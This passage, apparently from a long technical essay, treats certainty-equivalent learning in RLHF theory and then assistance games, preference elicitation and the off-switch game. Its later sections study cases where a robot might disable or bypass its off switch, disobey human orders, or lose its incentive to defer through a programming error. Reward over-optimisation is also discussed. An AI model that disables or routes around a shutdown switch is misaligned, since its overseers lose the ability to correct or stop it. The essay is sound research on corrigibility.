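In their consumption examples, planning as if today's beliefs were final comes close to full Bayesian planning. It becomes less accurate when consumers have a strong motive to save as a precaution, because treating a belief as final leaves out some of the risk. Suppose the chance of a good year is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. A consumer who treats the average, 0.5, as final puts the chance of two bad years in a row at 25 per cent. Under the consumer's own beliefs, it is actually (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or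 41 per cent, because a first bad year makes a second more likely. A consumer who worries little about running short would save almost the same amount with either figure, but a very cautious one wouldn't.

### What the successes have in common

In each of these cases, acting on a wrong estimate either produces evidence that it's wrong or does little harm. Noise reveals the hidden part of a linear system. Varied users reveal both options' weights even when the policy assigns the options wrongly, and after a disappointing result the assistant looks for another good option. When the error stays hidden, as when a and b are both off by the same factor, it doesn't change the action.

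To do as well as hedging, following the estimate also requires a sound starting point and a sound model. The control results assume that the initial estimates are already close, or that a controller keeps the system safe until they are. They also assume that the model can represent the true system, and Lee and colleagues' linear term is the penalty when it can't.

In the original running example, the users don't vary and no untried option looks better than A. A flat payoff also can't help there, because with two separate options a tiny error in the estimate can reverse the choice.

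An assistant often can't tell in advance whether the conditions hold. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that controller identifiability depends on the unknown parameters and generally can't be checked before learning, and Bastani and colleagues make the same point about the diversity of users. Sometimes prior knowledge is enough to tell, as with the pole's length. Otherwise the assistant has to check whether its data are still informative, as Greedy-First does, and explore if they aren't.

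## Can a system trained on human comparisons simply follow its reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human comparisons, then optimises a language model against it. In its basic form, RLHF is certainty-equivalent, because the training ignores how uncertain the fitted scores are. Developers also penalise the language model for departing from its starting point. Recent proofs show that this penalty can keep the language model trying enough different responses to correct its mistakes. Other results show the same method failing, mostly when the data are fixed, the penalty is weak or some responses are far better than others.

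### What a comparison reveals

The decision maker in the control problems observed a noisy version of the payoff, whereas in preference training people choose between two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model replaces the environment, which would normally return a reward for each action. Nobody observes the true value of a response, so a system that optimises a mistaken reward model doesn't get worse results than it predicted, and only new comparisons can expose the mistake.

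The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to scores. If response a has score r(a) and response b has score r(b), a person prefers a with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 5 gives it a 99.3 per cent chance. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. These differences are enough to choose among responses to one prompt, but not to tell whether any of those responses is good. A system that always gave the same response to a prompt would learn nothing from comparisons on that prompt, because each would compare the response with itself.

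Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model r̂ that makes the observed choices most probable. It maximises the sum of

log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser))

over all the comparisons. With only two responses, the fitted gap is the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Six wins in ten give a gap of 0.41 and nine in ten give 2.2. Ten wins in ten would make the gap infinite, so theorists usually assume a limit on the scores.

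Comparisons can also carry little information. In the running example, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth either 0.8 or 0.2. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, a person prefers B to A with probability 0.57 if B is good (0.8) and 0.43 if B is bad (0.2). One win for B raises the probability that B is good from 0.40 to 0.47, whereas one "like" raised it to 0.73. It would take about five wins in a row to match one "like".

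### The penalised objective

The starting point for this training is the reference policy, π₀, usually a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses. The developer looks for a policy π that maximises

average r̂ under π − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over responses drawn from π. It's zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely gives. A larger η weakens the penalty, so π can move further from π₀.

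The solution is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score:

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(η r̂(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute r̂(a) = (1/η) log(Z π*(a)/π₀(a)) into the objective. It becomes (log Z − KL(π, π*))/η, which is highest when π equals π*.

The resulting policy is random even though it treats the scores as exact. Suppose the reference policy picks A and B equally often and the fit puts B at 0.44. The policy then picks B 48.5 per cent of the time with η = 1, 23 per cent with η = 20, and 0.25 per cent with η = 100. Removing the penalty gives the certainty-equivalent assistant from the start of this discussion, which never picked B.

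### Why greedy training can work

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that this randomness can replace deliberate hedging. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a new prompt and draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person which response is better.
3. Refit the reward model by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
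4. Set the policy to the exact solution of the penalised objective for the new scores.

Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees added a bonus for uncertain responses or chose the second response to be as informative as possible. Wu and colleagues do neither, so they also avoid the heavy computation that confidence bounds often require.

The proof starts by bounding how far the policy can move from the reference policy. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then exp(ηr̂) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z, which is an average of such terms. The ratio π(a)/π₀(a) therefore lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). With η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 10 per cent of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7 per cent, however badly the reward model underrates it. Unlike in the examples of incomplete learning, an unlucky fit can't cut off the feedback needed to correct it.

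The payoff is also flat around the best policy, as it was in linear control. Wu and colleagues measure regret as the shortfall in the penalised objective, and they show that the shortfall in one round is at most η times an average squared error in the scores. The bounded ratio ensures that the scores can't be much less accurate on the responses the policy gives than on those in the data. Since the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, the total regret is at most of order

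exp(η) × d × log(NT/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and d measures how many substantially different comparisons it takes to tell them apart.

The "greedy" algorithm still explores a good deal, because its current policy is random and the second response in every pair comes from a reference policy that keeps producing its full range of responses. The algorithm is therefore closer to the linear controllers that follow their estimate and add noise than to an assistant that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

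The regret also counts only the current policy's response. The reference policy doesn't improve, so counting its responses would add a fixed average loss per round and make regret grow in proportion to T. Leaving them out is reasonable when paid raters judge the pairs before release, but harder to justify when an assistant learns from its own user, who has to read both responses.

The factor exp(η) is about 2.7 when η = 1, but about 22,000 when η = 10 and 485 million when η = 20. As η grows, the penalty and the guarantee both weaken, and the problem approaches ordinary greedy choice, which can get stuck on a suboptimal option forever. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary.

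The simulations use six possible actions and η = 1. Regret grew in much the same way under greedy training and two versions with an optimistic bonus, though greedy training ended with slightly more. This supports the theorem where the penalty is strong and exploration happens almost automatically. With scores between 0 and 1 and a reference policy that picks the six actions equally often, even the ideal policy at η = 1 picks the best action at most about 35 per cent of the time. The simulations don't test the weak penalties at which the bound becomes uninformative.

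### Judging only the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that log T regret understates how fast greedy training learns. Regret in the penalised objective reaches zero only when the policy gives every response exactly the right probability. Many applications need only the best response, for example when a system generates several drafts and uses the reward model to choose one.

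Kang therefore measures what the system would lose by giving the response that the current reward model ranks highest. To collect data, the system still draws responses from its random policy. Both responses in a pair come from the current policy, unlike in Wu and colleagues' algorithm.

Under this measure, total online regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. In the offline case, where all the comparisons come from the reference policy before training starts, the expected loss shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. Reducing the loss to ε therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), whereas the corresponding guarantee for the penalised objective requires a number proportional to 1/ε.

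These rates depend on Kang's assumption that, for every candidate reward function and almost every prompt, the best response beats the second-best by at least some fixed margin. Once the errors in the scores are smaller than half that margin, the top-ranked response is the best one and the loss is zero. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

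Without a margin, the reward model can keep misranking responses that are nearly tied, although each mistake does little harm. Near-ties seem common among language-model responses, since changing one word often makes almost no difference. Kang interprets the margin condition as applying to candidate responses that people can meaningfully tell apart.

The limit on total loss can still be enormous. Kang's formula gives more than 270 million times the largest possible loss in one round if the scores lie within 1 of their average, η = 1, and every candidate that picks the wrong response fits the data worse by at least 0.1 in average log-likelihood. In Kang's simulation, which again used six actions, learning was much faster than this limit guarantees. With η set to 1, 2 or 3, the average loss from the top-ranked action over 50 runs fell almost to zero well before round 100. In the offline version,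 with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a curve proportional to 1/n.

Kang chose the simulated problem for its margin. The program generated random problems until it found one in which the best action led by at least 0.2 in all 20,000 possible contexts, and the 47th qualified. The true rewards met the margin condition, but the full set of candidates didn't, because one candidate scored every action equally. The simulation shows that fast learning can occur on a favourable problem, and the search suggests that such problems may be uncommon even with only six actions.

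### Fixed data and lucky scores

Developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy can't generate the data that would correct it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that following the maximum-likelihood scores can then fail badly. In their four-action example, the action with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons n above one. The loss of a pessimistic policy based on the same data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

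Suppose A is worth 0.5, B is worth 0.2 and C is worth 0, and the reward model's scores must lie between 0 and 1. The data contain 10,000 comparisons of A with B, but only one of A with C, which has a 38 per cent chance of favouring C. If it does, and A's score is at its true value of 0.5, the maximum-likelihood fit raises C's score to the limit of 1. A policy that picks the highest-scoring option will then always pick C. The expected loss is 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19, and another million comparisons of A with B wouldn't reduce it.

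A pessimistic policy wouldn't choose C based on one lucky win. Zhu and colleagues build a set of parameters that contains the true ones with high probability, then choose the policy whose worst value within that set is highest. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, they measure each response against a baseline, such as the most common type of response in the data. Otherwise the policy would have to allow for an unknown constant added to every response's reward, and the uncertainty could look unlimited even when the data are sufficient to identify the best choice.

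The pessimistic guarantee requires good data on the best policy, or on another policy one is content to match, but not on every bad response. Zhu and colleagues also show that, on problems with this kind of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic policy's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

The failure of a top-score policy doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, because the policy in their theorem keeps the penalty, which weakens as η rises. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B almost equally often, and C once in 10,000 responses. If C's score is wrongly 1, the penalised policy gives C only 0.02 per cent of the time when η = 1, about 3 per cent when η = 10, and 81 per cent when η = 20. With a strong penalty, following the estimate is already cautious, because the policy stays close to responses that the data cover.

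Wu and colleagues' offline theorem has the same dependence on the penalty. To come within ε of the best penalised policy, it requires at least

6η × exp(2η + 1) × C₀ × log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The part that depends on η is about 120 when η = 1 and about 79 billion when η = 10.

### When the penalty is too weak

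If training continues for long enough against a fixed reward model, the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and others that true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues. The policy drifts towards responses unlike those that people judged, where the reward model's errors are largest, and training favours the responses that the reward model scores too highly.

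The usual penalty is supposed to prevent this drift. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it's too weak, and that existing algorithms therefore need more data than they should. Their argument depends on a policy's coverage coefficient, which is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over responses drawn from π. In the example with C, a policy that always gives A has a coefficient of about 2, while one that always gives C has a coefficient of 10,000. The amount of data a good pessimistic method needs depends on the coefficient of the policy one wants to match, here 2, while for methods that simply follow the fitted scores it typically depends on the largest coefficient among the policies they might choose, here 10,000.

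The Kullback–Leibler penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it differs too little between the two policies. It is log 10,000, or about 9.2, for always giving C, and about 0.7 for always giving A. Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio itself. Up to a constant factor, this divergence equals the coverage coefficient minus 1, so the penalty rises directly as the policy moves toward responses with little data.

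Suppose the penalty is half the average squared value of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 under the reference policy, divided by η. The best ratio then rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially, with a minimum of zero. At η = 20, this policy gives C in about 0.12 per cent of responses, compared with 81 per cent under the usual penalty. It gives A in almost all the others, so it still improves on the reference policy.

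Huang and colleagues' method changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They prove, assuming the Bradley–Terry model, that the modified method needs good coverage only of the policy one wants to match. They also show that no method can have this kind of guarantee if preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

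Wu and colleagues allow circular preferences. They look for a policy that does well against any opponent and assume that the reference policy covers both sides of each comparison. The number of offline comparisons then depends even more strongly on η, up to exp(8η). So the two sets of theorems are compatible, and they apply to different penalties. Greedy training has a useful guarantee when η is small, while Huang and colleagues' objection matters most when η is large enough for an overrated response to dominate the policy's output.

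### When one answer is much better

Wu and colleagues assume that scores lie between 0 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 1. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response only 73 per cent of the time. The assumption therefore rules out any pair of responses on which people agree more often than that, such as a correct and an obviously wrong answer to an arithmetic question.

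*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when scores can differ by a larger amount, up to R_max. Suppose two good responses score 9 and 10 and a poor one scores 0. When people compare the two good responses directly, they prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are usually enough to rank them. Ranking them by comparing each with the poor response takes tens of thousands of comparisons, because the response scoring 9 loses only about once in 8,100 comparisons and the one scoring 10 about once in 22,000.

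Chen and colleagues object to Wu and colleagues' practice of drawing the second response from the reference policy. This guarantees exploration at first, but once the current policy has improved, it wins nearly every comparison, and those comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further. Earlier optimistic algorithms had the same weakness, and their guarantees required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with R_max.

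Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the opponent in stages. They train a policy against a fixed opponent, make the resulting policy the new opponent, and repeat this about R_max times. Even a poor opponent is useful at first, because a policy that reliably beats it must be better by at least a constant amount. Within each stage, the algorithm adds an optimistic bonus for responses that might have a high probability of beating the opponent. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in preferences instead of scores. The bonus used here is also based on preferences.

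The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to R_max⁷/ε². *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a different sampling scheme and also reports a regret bound that is polynomial in all of the model's parameters. Replacing an exponential with a polynomial may not help at realistic values of R_max. If R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million and exp(R_max) is about 22,000. Going by these factors alone, the polynomial becomes smaller only when R_max exceeds about 21, where people would choose the worse response about once in two billion comparisons.

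### What exploration adds in practice

Chen and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They compared it with two versions of DPO, each trained in three rounds with new comparisons in every round. Iterative DPO relies on the model's own randomness for exploration. XPO adds an optimistic bonus based on scores. A separate reward model played the part of the human rater. The results after the third round were:

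| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score, different judge | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

The rater used in training also judged the win rates in the first two columns of results, where the new method leads iterative DPO by only about one percentage point. Its lead is larger on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which corrects for length and uses another judge. But Chen and colleagues consider such benchmarks a poor guide, because in normal use the same people's preferences would apply in training and testing. They prefer the training rater's win rates, by which exploration helped slightly.

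The comparison is also imperfect because the version they ran leaves out the part of the bonus that was too slow to compute. The remaining part tends to lengthen responses. Their responses were about 4 per cent longer than those of iterative DPO, which could affect the judgements in the first two columns.

They also tested their objection to using the reference policy as an opponent. In iterative DPO, they drew either both responses from the latest policy or one from it and one from the original model. After two rounds, the win rates against the original model were almost equal, at 87.0 and 86.8 per cent. After three, they were 91.2 and 89.4 per cent. The growing gap fits the theory, though these two comparisons can't show how large it would become.

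Google DeepMind researchers report a much larger gain. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. They developed four algorithms:

- Offline training collects all the comparisons from the original model, then fits a reward model and optimises it once.
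- Periodic training repeats that process, collecting each new set of comparisons from the latest policy.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts.
- Information-directed exploration also tracks uncertainty about the rewards, using several reward estimates side by side, and uses it to choose which responses the rater compares.

The exploring algorithm matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million comparisons it would match offline training on a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

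The tenfold gain reflects more than exploration. Compared with offline training, the winning algorithm also updates continuously and adds a small positive adjustment to each training signal, which prevents performance from collapsing after many batches. The fair test of hedging compares online training with and without the uncertainty estimates. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier studies of active exploration at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

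Their algorithms also fall outside Wu and colleagues' theorem, because they penalise the policy for departing from a moving average of its own recent versions. As that average moves, the policy need not stay within a fixed ratio of the original model, so the penalty may not bring neglected responses back. This is one reason to expect deliberate exploration to help more in this kind of training than it did in Wu and colleagues' small simulations.

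### Penalty strength and the measure of regret

A system can follow its reward model safely if the reference policy often gives the responses that matter and the penalty is strong enough to preserve them. But a strong penalty has a drawback that neither Wu and colleagues nor Kang counts as regret. In the running example, suppose B is truly worth 0.8 but the reward model estimates its value at 0.2, and the reference policy picks A and B equally often. The table shows how the penalty affects a system that draws all its responses from the current policy.

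| η | Chance of picking B under the wrong scores | Average number of responses before B first appears | Loss per response after the scores are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.3 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 4.7% | 21 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 404 | 0.0007 |

With η = 1, the system quickly gets evidence about B but keeps giving A 43 per cent of the time after it has learned that B is better. Those responses count as correct under the penalised objective, and they don't affect Kang's measure, which depends only on the top of the ranking. The user still loses 0.128 per response. With η = 20, the user eventually loses almost nothing, but the system may give hundreds of responses before it tries B again.

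If s is the chance of picking the option with the lower score, the wait costs about 0.3/s and the remaining randomness costs about 0.3s per response. Over n responses, the total is therefore about

0.3 × (1/s + sn)

if a single appearance of B is enough to correct the scores. This is smallest when s = 1/√n. For 10,000 responses, s should be 1 per cent, which corresponds to an η of about 15, and each part of the loss is then about 30. It's the same trade-off that a linear controller faces when it adds noise to learn about its system. Measured by what the user receives, greedy training with a fixed penalty has regret that grows in proportion to n, and the penalty has to weaken over time to bring the growth down to √n.

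The outcome also depends on how often the reference policy gives each response. If the reference policy gave B once in a million responses, a system with η = 1 could give B at most about 2.7 times in a million, even with a perfect reward model. If the reference policy never gave B, optimisation under this penalty could not produce it, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight gives zero.

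## What does an assistant gain by staying uncertain about what a person wants?

An assistant can ask a person what they want, wait for them to act first, or leave a decision to them. Each of these takes time or effort, and an assistant that treats its estimate of the person's preferences as exact expects no benefit in return. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF discourages a language model from asking clarifying questions or hedging its answers, because it trains the model to give highly rated single replies.

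### People who are unsure of their own tastes

Textbook decision theory assumes that people know how much they would value each outcome and are unsure only about which outcome they will get. In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot dropped this assumption in their theory of adaptive utility. A person starts with a prior over the parameters of their own utility function and updates it by Bayes' rule as they experience the results of their choices. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment in information. This is probing to learn about the decision maker's own tastes. The theory attracted little follow-up, and more than thirty years after it first appeared, Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, noted that its foundations were still largely unexplored.

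Someone who has never tried B can't tell an assistant whether they like it, and their behaviour is easy to misread. Suppose the user in the running example chooses for themselves, starting from the same 0.4 probability that B is good. They pick A first, because B's expected value is only 0.44. An assistant that assumes the user knows their own tastes will conclude that B is worth 0.2, even though the choice gives no evidence of B's value. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant for someone in this position and warns that methods which assume settled preferences can fail. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of its co-authors worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, but still counts the need to model the person's learning among the paper's main contributions.

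### What a question is worth

Suppose the user does know B's value and will reveal it if asked. As before, the answer raises the expected value of a single choice from 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the question is worth asking if the user's lost time and annoyance amount to less than 0.12.

Real answers can be wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, an assistant that follows it gains 0.3 when it correctly picks B and loses 0.3 when it wrongly does. The question is then worth

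0.4q × 0.3 − 0.6(1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.30q − 0.18

which is 0.09 for an answer that is 90 per cent reliable. At 60 per cent or below, the question is worth nothing, because a "yes" no longer makes B look better than A. Even a perfect answer would be worthless if A were worth 0.85.

With more rounds ahead, the assistant can use the answer more often, but it could also learn about B by trying it. Over ten rounds, a perfect answer adds 1.20 for an assistant that would otherwise always pick A, but only 0.55 for one that follows the exact plan, which already earns 5.65 out of a possible 6.20. Over a hundred rounds, the schedule of nine trials earns about 59.8 out of 62, so asking would add only about 2.2.

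Researchers on preference elicitation study how to choose a series of questions. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed in 2000 that a system should keep a probability distribution over the user's utility function, ask the question with the highest expected value, and stop when further questions are expected to add too little. A system that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. In the running example, one answer with 60 per cent reliability is worth nothing, but two such answers with independent errors are worth about 0.014 together, because two "yes" answers raise B's expected value to 0.56. Craig Boutilier's 2002 formulation accounts for such combinations by treating elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which part of the state, here the user's utility function, is hidden.

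### Assistance games

In the elicitation problem, the user only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player who also acts. In each round, the person and the assistant both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a prior over θ. Researchers now usually call this setup an assistance game. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward. The reward includes no bonus for teaching or asking, so the players teach or ask only when doing so increases their expected shared reward.

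Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their behaviour, usually assuming that they act as they would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an office-supplies example to show why a person shouldn't behave that way. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

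Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, they would give up only 0.02, and the assistant would make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever

2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) ≤ 1 + 50

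and the matching condition for paperclips also holds, which means that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. After the demonstration, the assistant simply acts on the posterior mean. This loses nothing, because there is nothing left to learn.

The same demonstration means different things depending on the person's strategy. A demonstration of one of each implies that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person is working as if alone, but only that it's between 0.45 and 0.55 if they are teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence on the person's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. This dependence also makes the ideal solution hard to use, because the two players need to coordinate before they start, and nobody can program the person.

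Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. One demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place, while the other gave up some reward to show the robot more of what was valuable. The robot made better decisions after the second kind of demonstration, whether the rewards depended on three features or ten. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

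Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the work by an exponential factor and no longer requires the person to be rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the person sees a hidden state and the assistant sees only the person's actions. Its algorithms approach about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward the best pair of policies would earn, and the total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable.

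### Learning first, or learning along the way

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and others compare assistance with a simpler design that finishes learning what the person wants before it acts. As Laidlaw and colleagues explain, Shah's group showed that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a POMDP. That assistant can ask questions and do useful work in any order.

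The timing of a question matters even in the running example. Suppose the choice between A and B has only a 10 per cent chance of coming up, and asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.05. A perfect answer obtained in advance is worth 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012, which is less than 0.05, so a system that has to finish learning before it acts shouldn't ask. An assistant that can wait asks only if the choice comes up, for an expected gain of 0.1 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.007. It can also start work that the answer won't affect, such as digging the foundation of a house before it knows what the roof should look like.

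### When should an assistant let itself be overruled?

Letting the person veto an action is another way of asking about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The argument is easy to follow in the running example if a veto means that the user gets A instead of B. Let p be the assistant's probability that B is good, and suppose it's above one half, so that the assistant would pick B if left alone. Compared with A, B gains 0.3 if it's good and loses 0.3 if it's bad. Acting at once is worth 0.3(2p − 1) on average. If the user misjudges B with probability e, proposing B and waiting is worth 0.3(p − e). Waiting is better when

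e < 1 − p

so the assistant should defer as long as the user is less likely to be wrong about B than it is.

An assistant that treats its estimate as exact sets 1 − p to zero. It is then indifferent between waiting and acting if the user never makes mistakes, and prefers to act without waiting if the user makes any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the user is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that an assistant certain of the action's value has reason to wait only if the user is rational.

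They also derive the incentive to wait when the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It equals

σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, for example because lightning struck it. Waiting pays only if the person's judgement carries enough information to make up for that loss. Their example of a case where it doesn't is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

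*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person first sends the robot a message about their preferences. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it's uncertain about what the person wants.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. They also point out that the robot in their model can learn only from the person. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

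Even a correct level of uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. In the running example, each "like" multiplies the odds that B is good by four. Once likes outnumber dislikes by three, the probability that B is bad is about 2.3 per cent. The assistant would then stop deferring to a user who misjudges B 5 per cent of the time. If its model of the user is right, this makes the user better off.

### When the model of the person is wrong

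*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot's model of a person is wrong. In each round, the person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot assumes that each action's value is a weighted sum of its features and that the person usually, but not always, orders the best action. If the model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior mean of these weights does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. In the long run, it obeys an order only when the order is for the best action.

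If the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that picks the best action for its estimate never strictly prefers it, even if the person orders it every time. The person may be ordering it because of a third feature, but a robot whose model lacks that feature can only treat the order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model does much less harm. In the simulations, it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still gained from acting on its own estimate.

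A robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate of a person's preferences will rank actions the same way even if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, because the misjudgement scales all its estimated weights by the same factor. The same misjudgement can change the choice of a robot that acts on the posterior mean, because the posterior mean also depends on the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys a person's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order best.

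Milli and colleagues use that property to test the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether learning from each order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If its choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing some features, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The check works for a certainty-equivalent robot, but they knew of no equally simple check for the Bayesian robot.

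*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can remove the incentive to defer. In its example, an action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, the two values of θ are equally likely, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The programmers have a 10 per cent chance of getting a sign wrong, which would make the system value the action at 2 or 54. A faulty system prefers the action for both values of θ, so nothing it learns from the person about θ changes its choice. The error and the bad value of θ coincide 5 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected reward by 2.5. Since the reward never exceeds 2, the person is better off not using the system.

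An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because a faulty system has no incentive to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. That strategy yields 1 with a working system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if a faulty system can bypass the switch.

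The system in Carey's example was uncertain about θ but had no doubt about the formula that contained it. Uncertainty protects a person only against errors that the system treats as possible, and no practical system can consider every possible error. Carey therefore prefers safeguards that depend on one small, verified component rather than on a correct prior and reward model. The assistant in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) instead tries to increase the person's control over their surroundings, without relying on a list of possible goals or inferring what the person wants to do with that control.

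### A building assistant in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. The score goes up by 1 each time a block is correctly placed or removed and down by 1 for each mistake.

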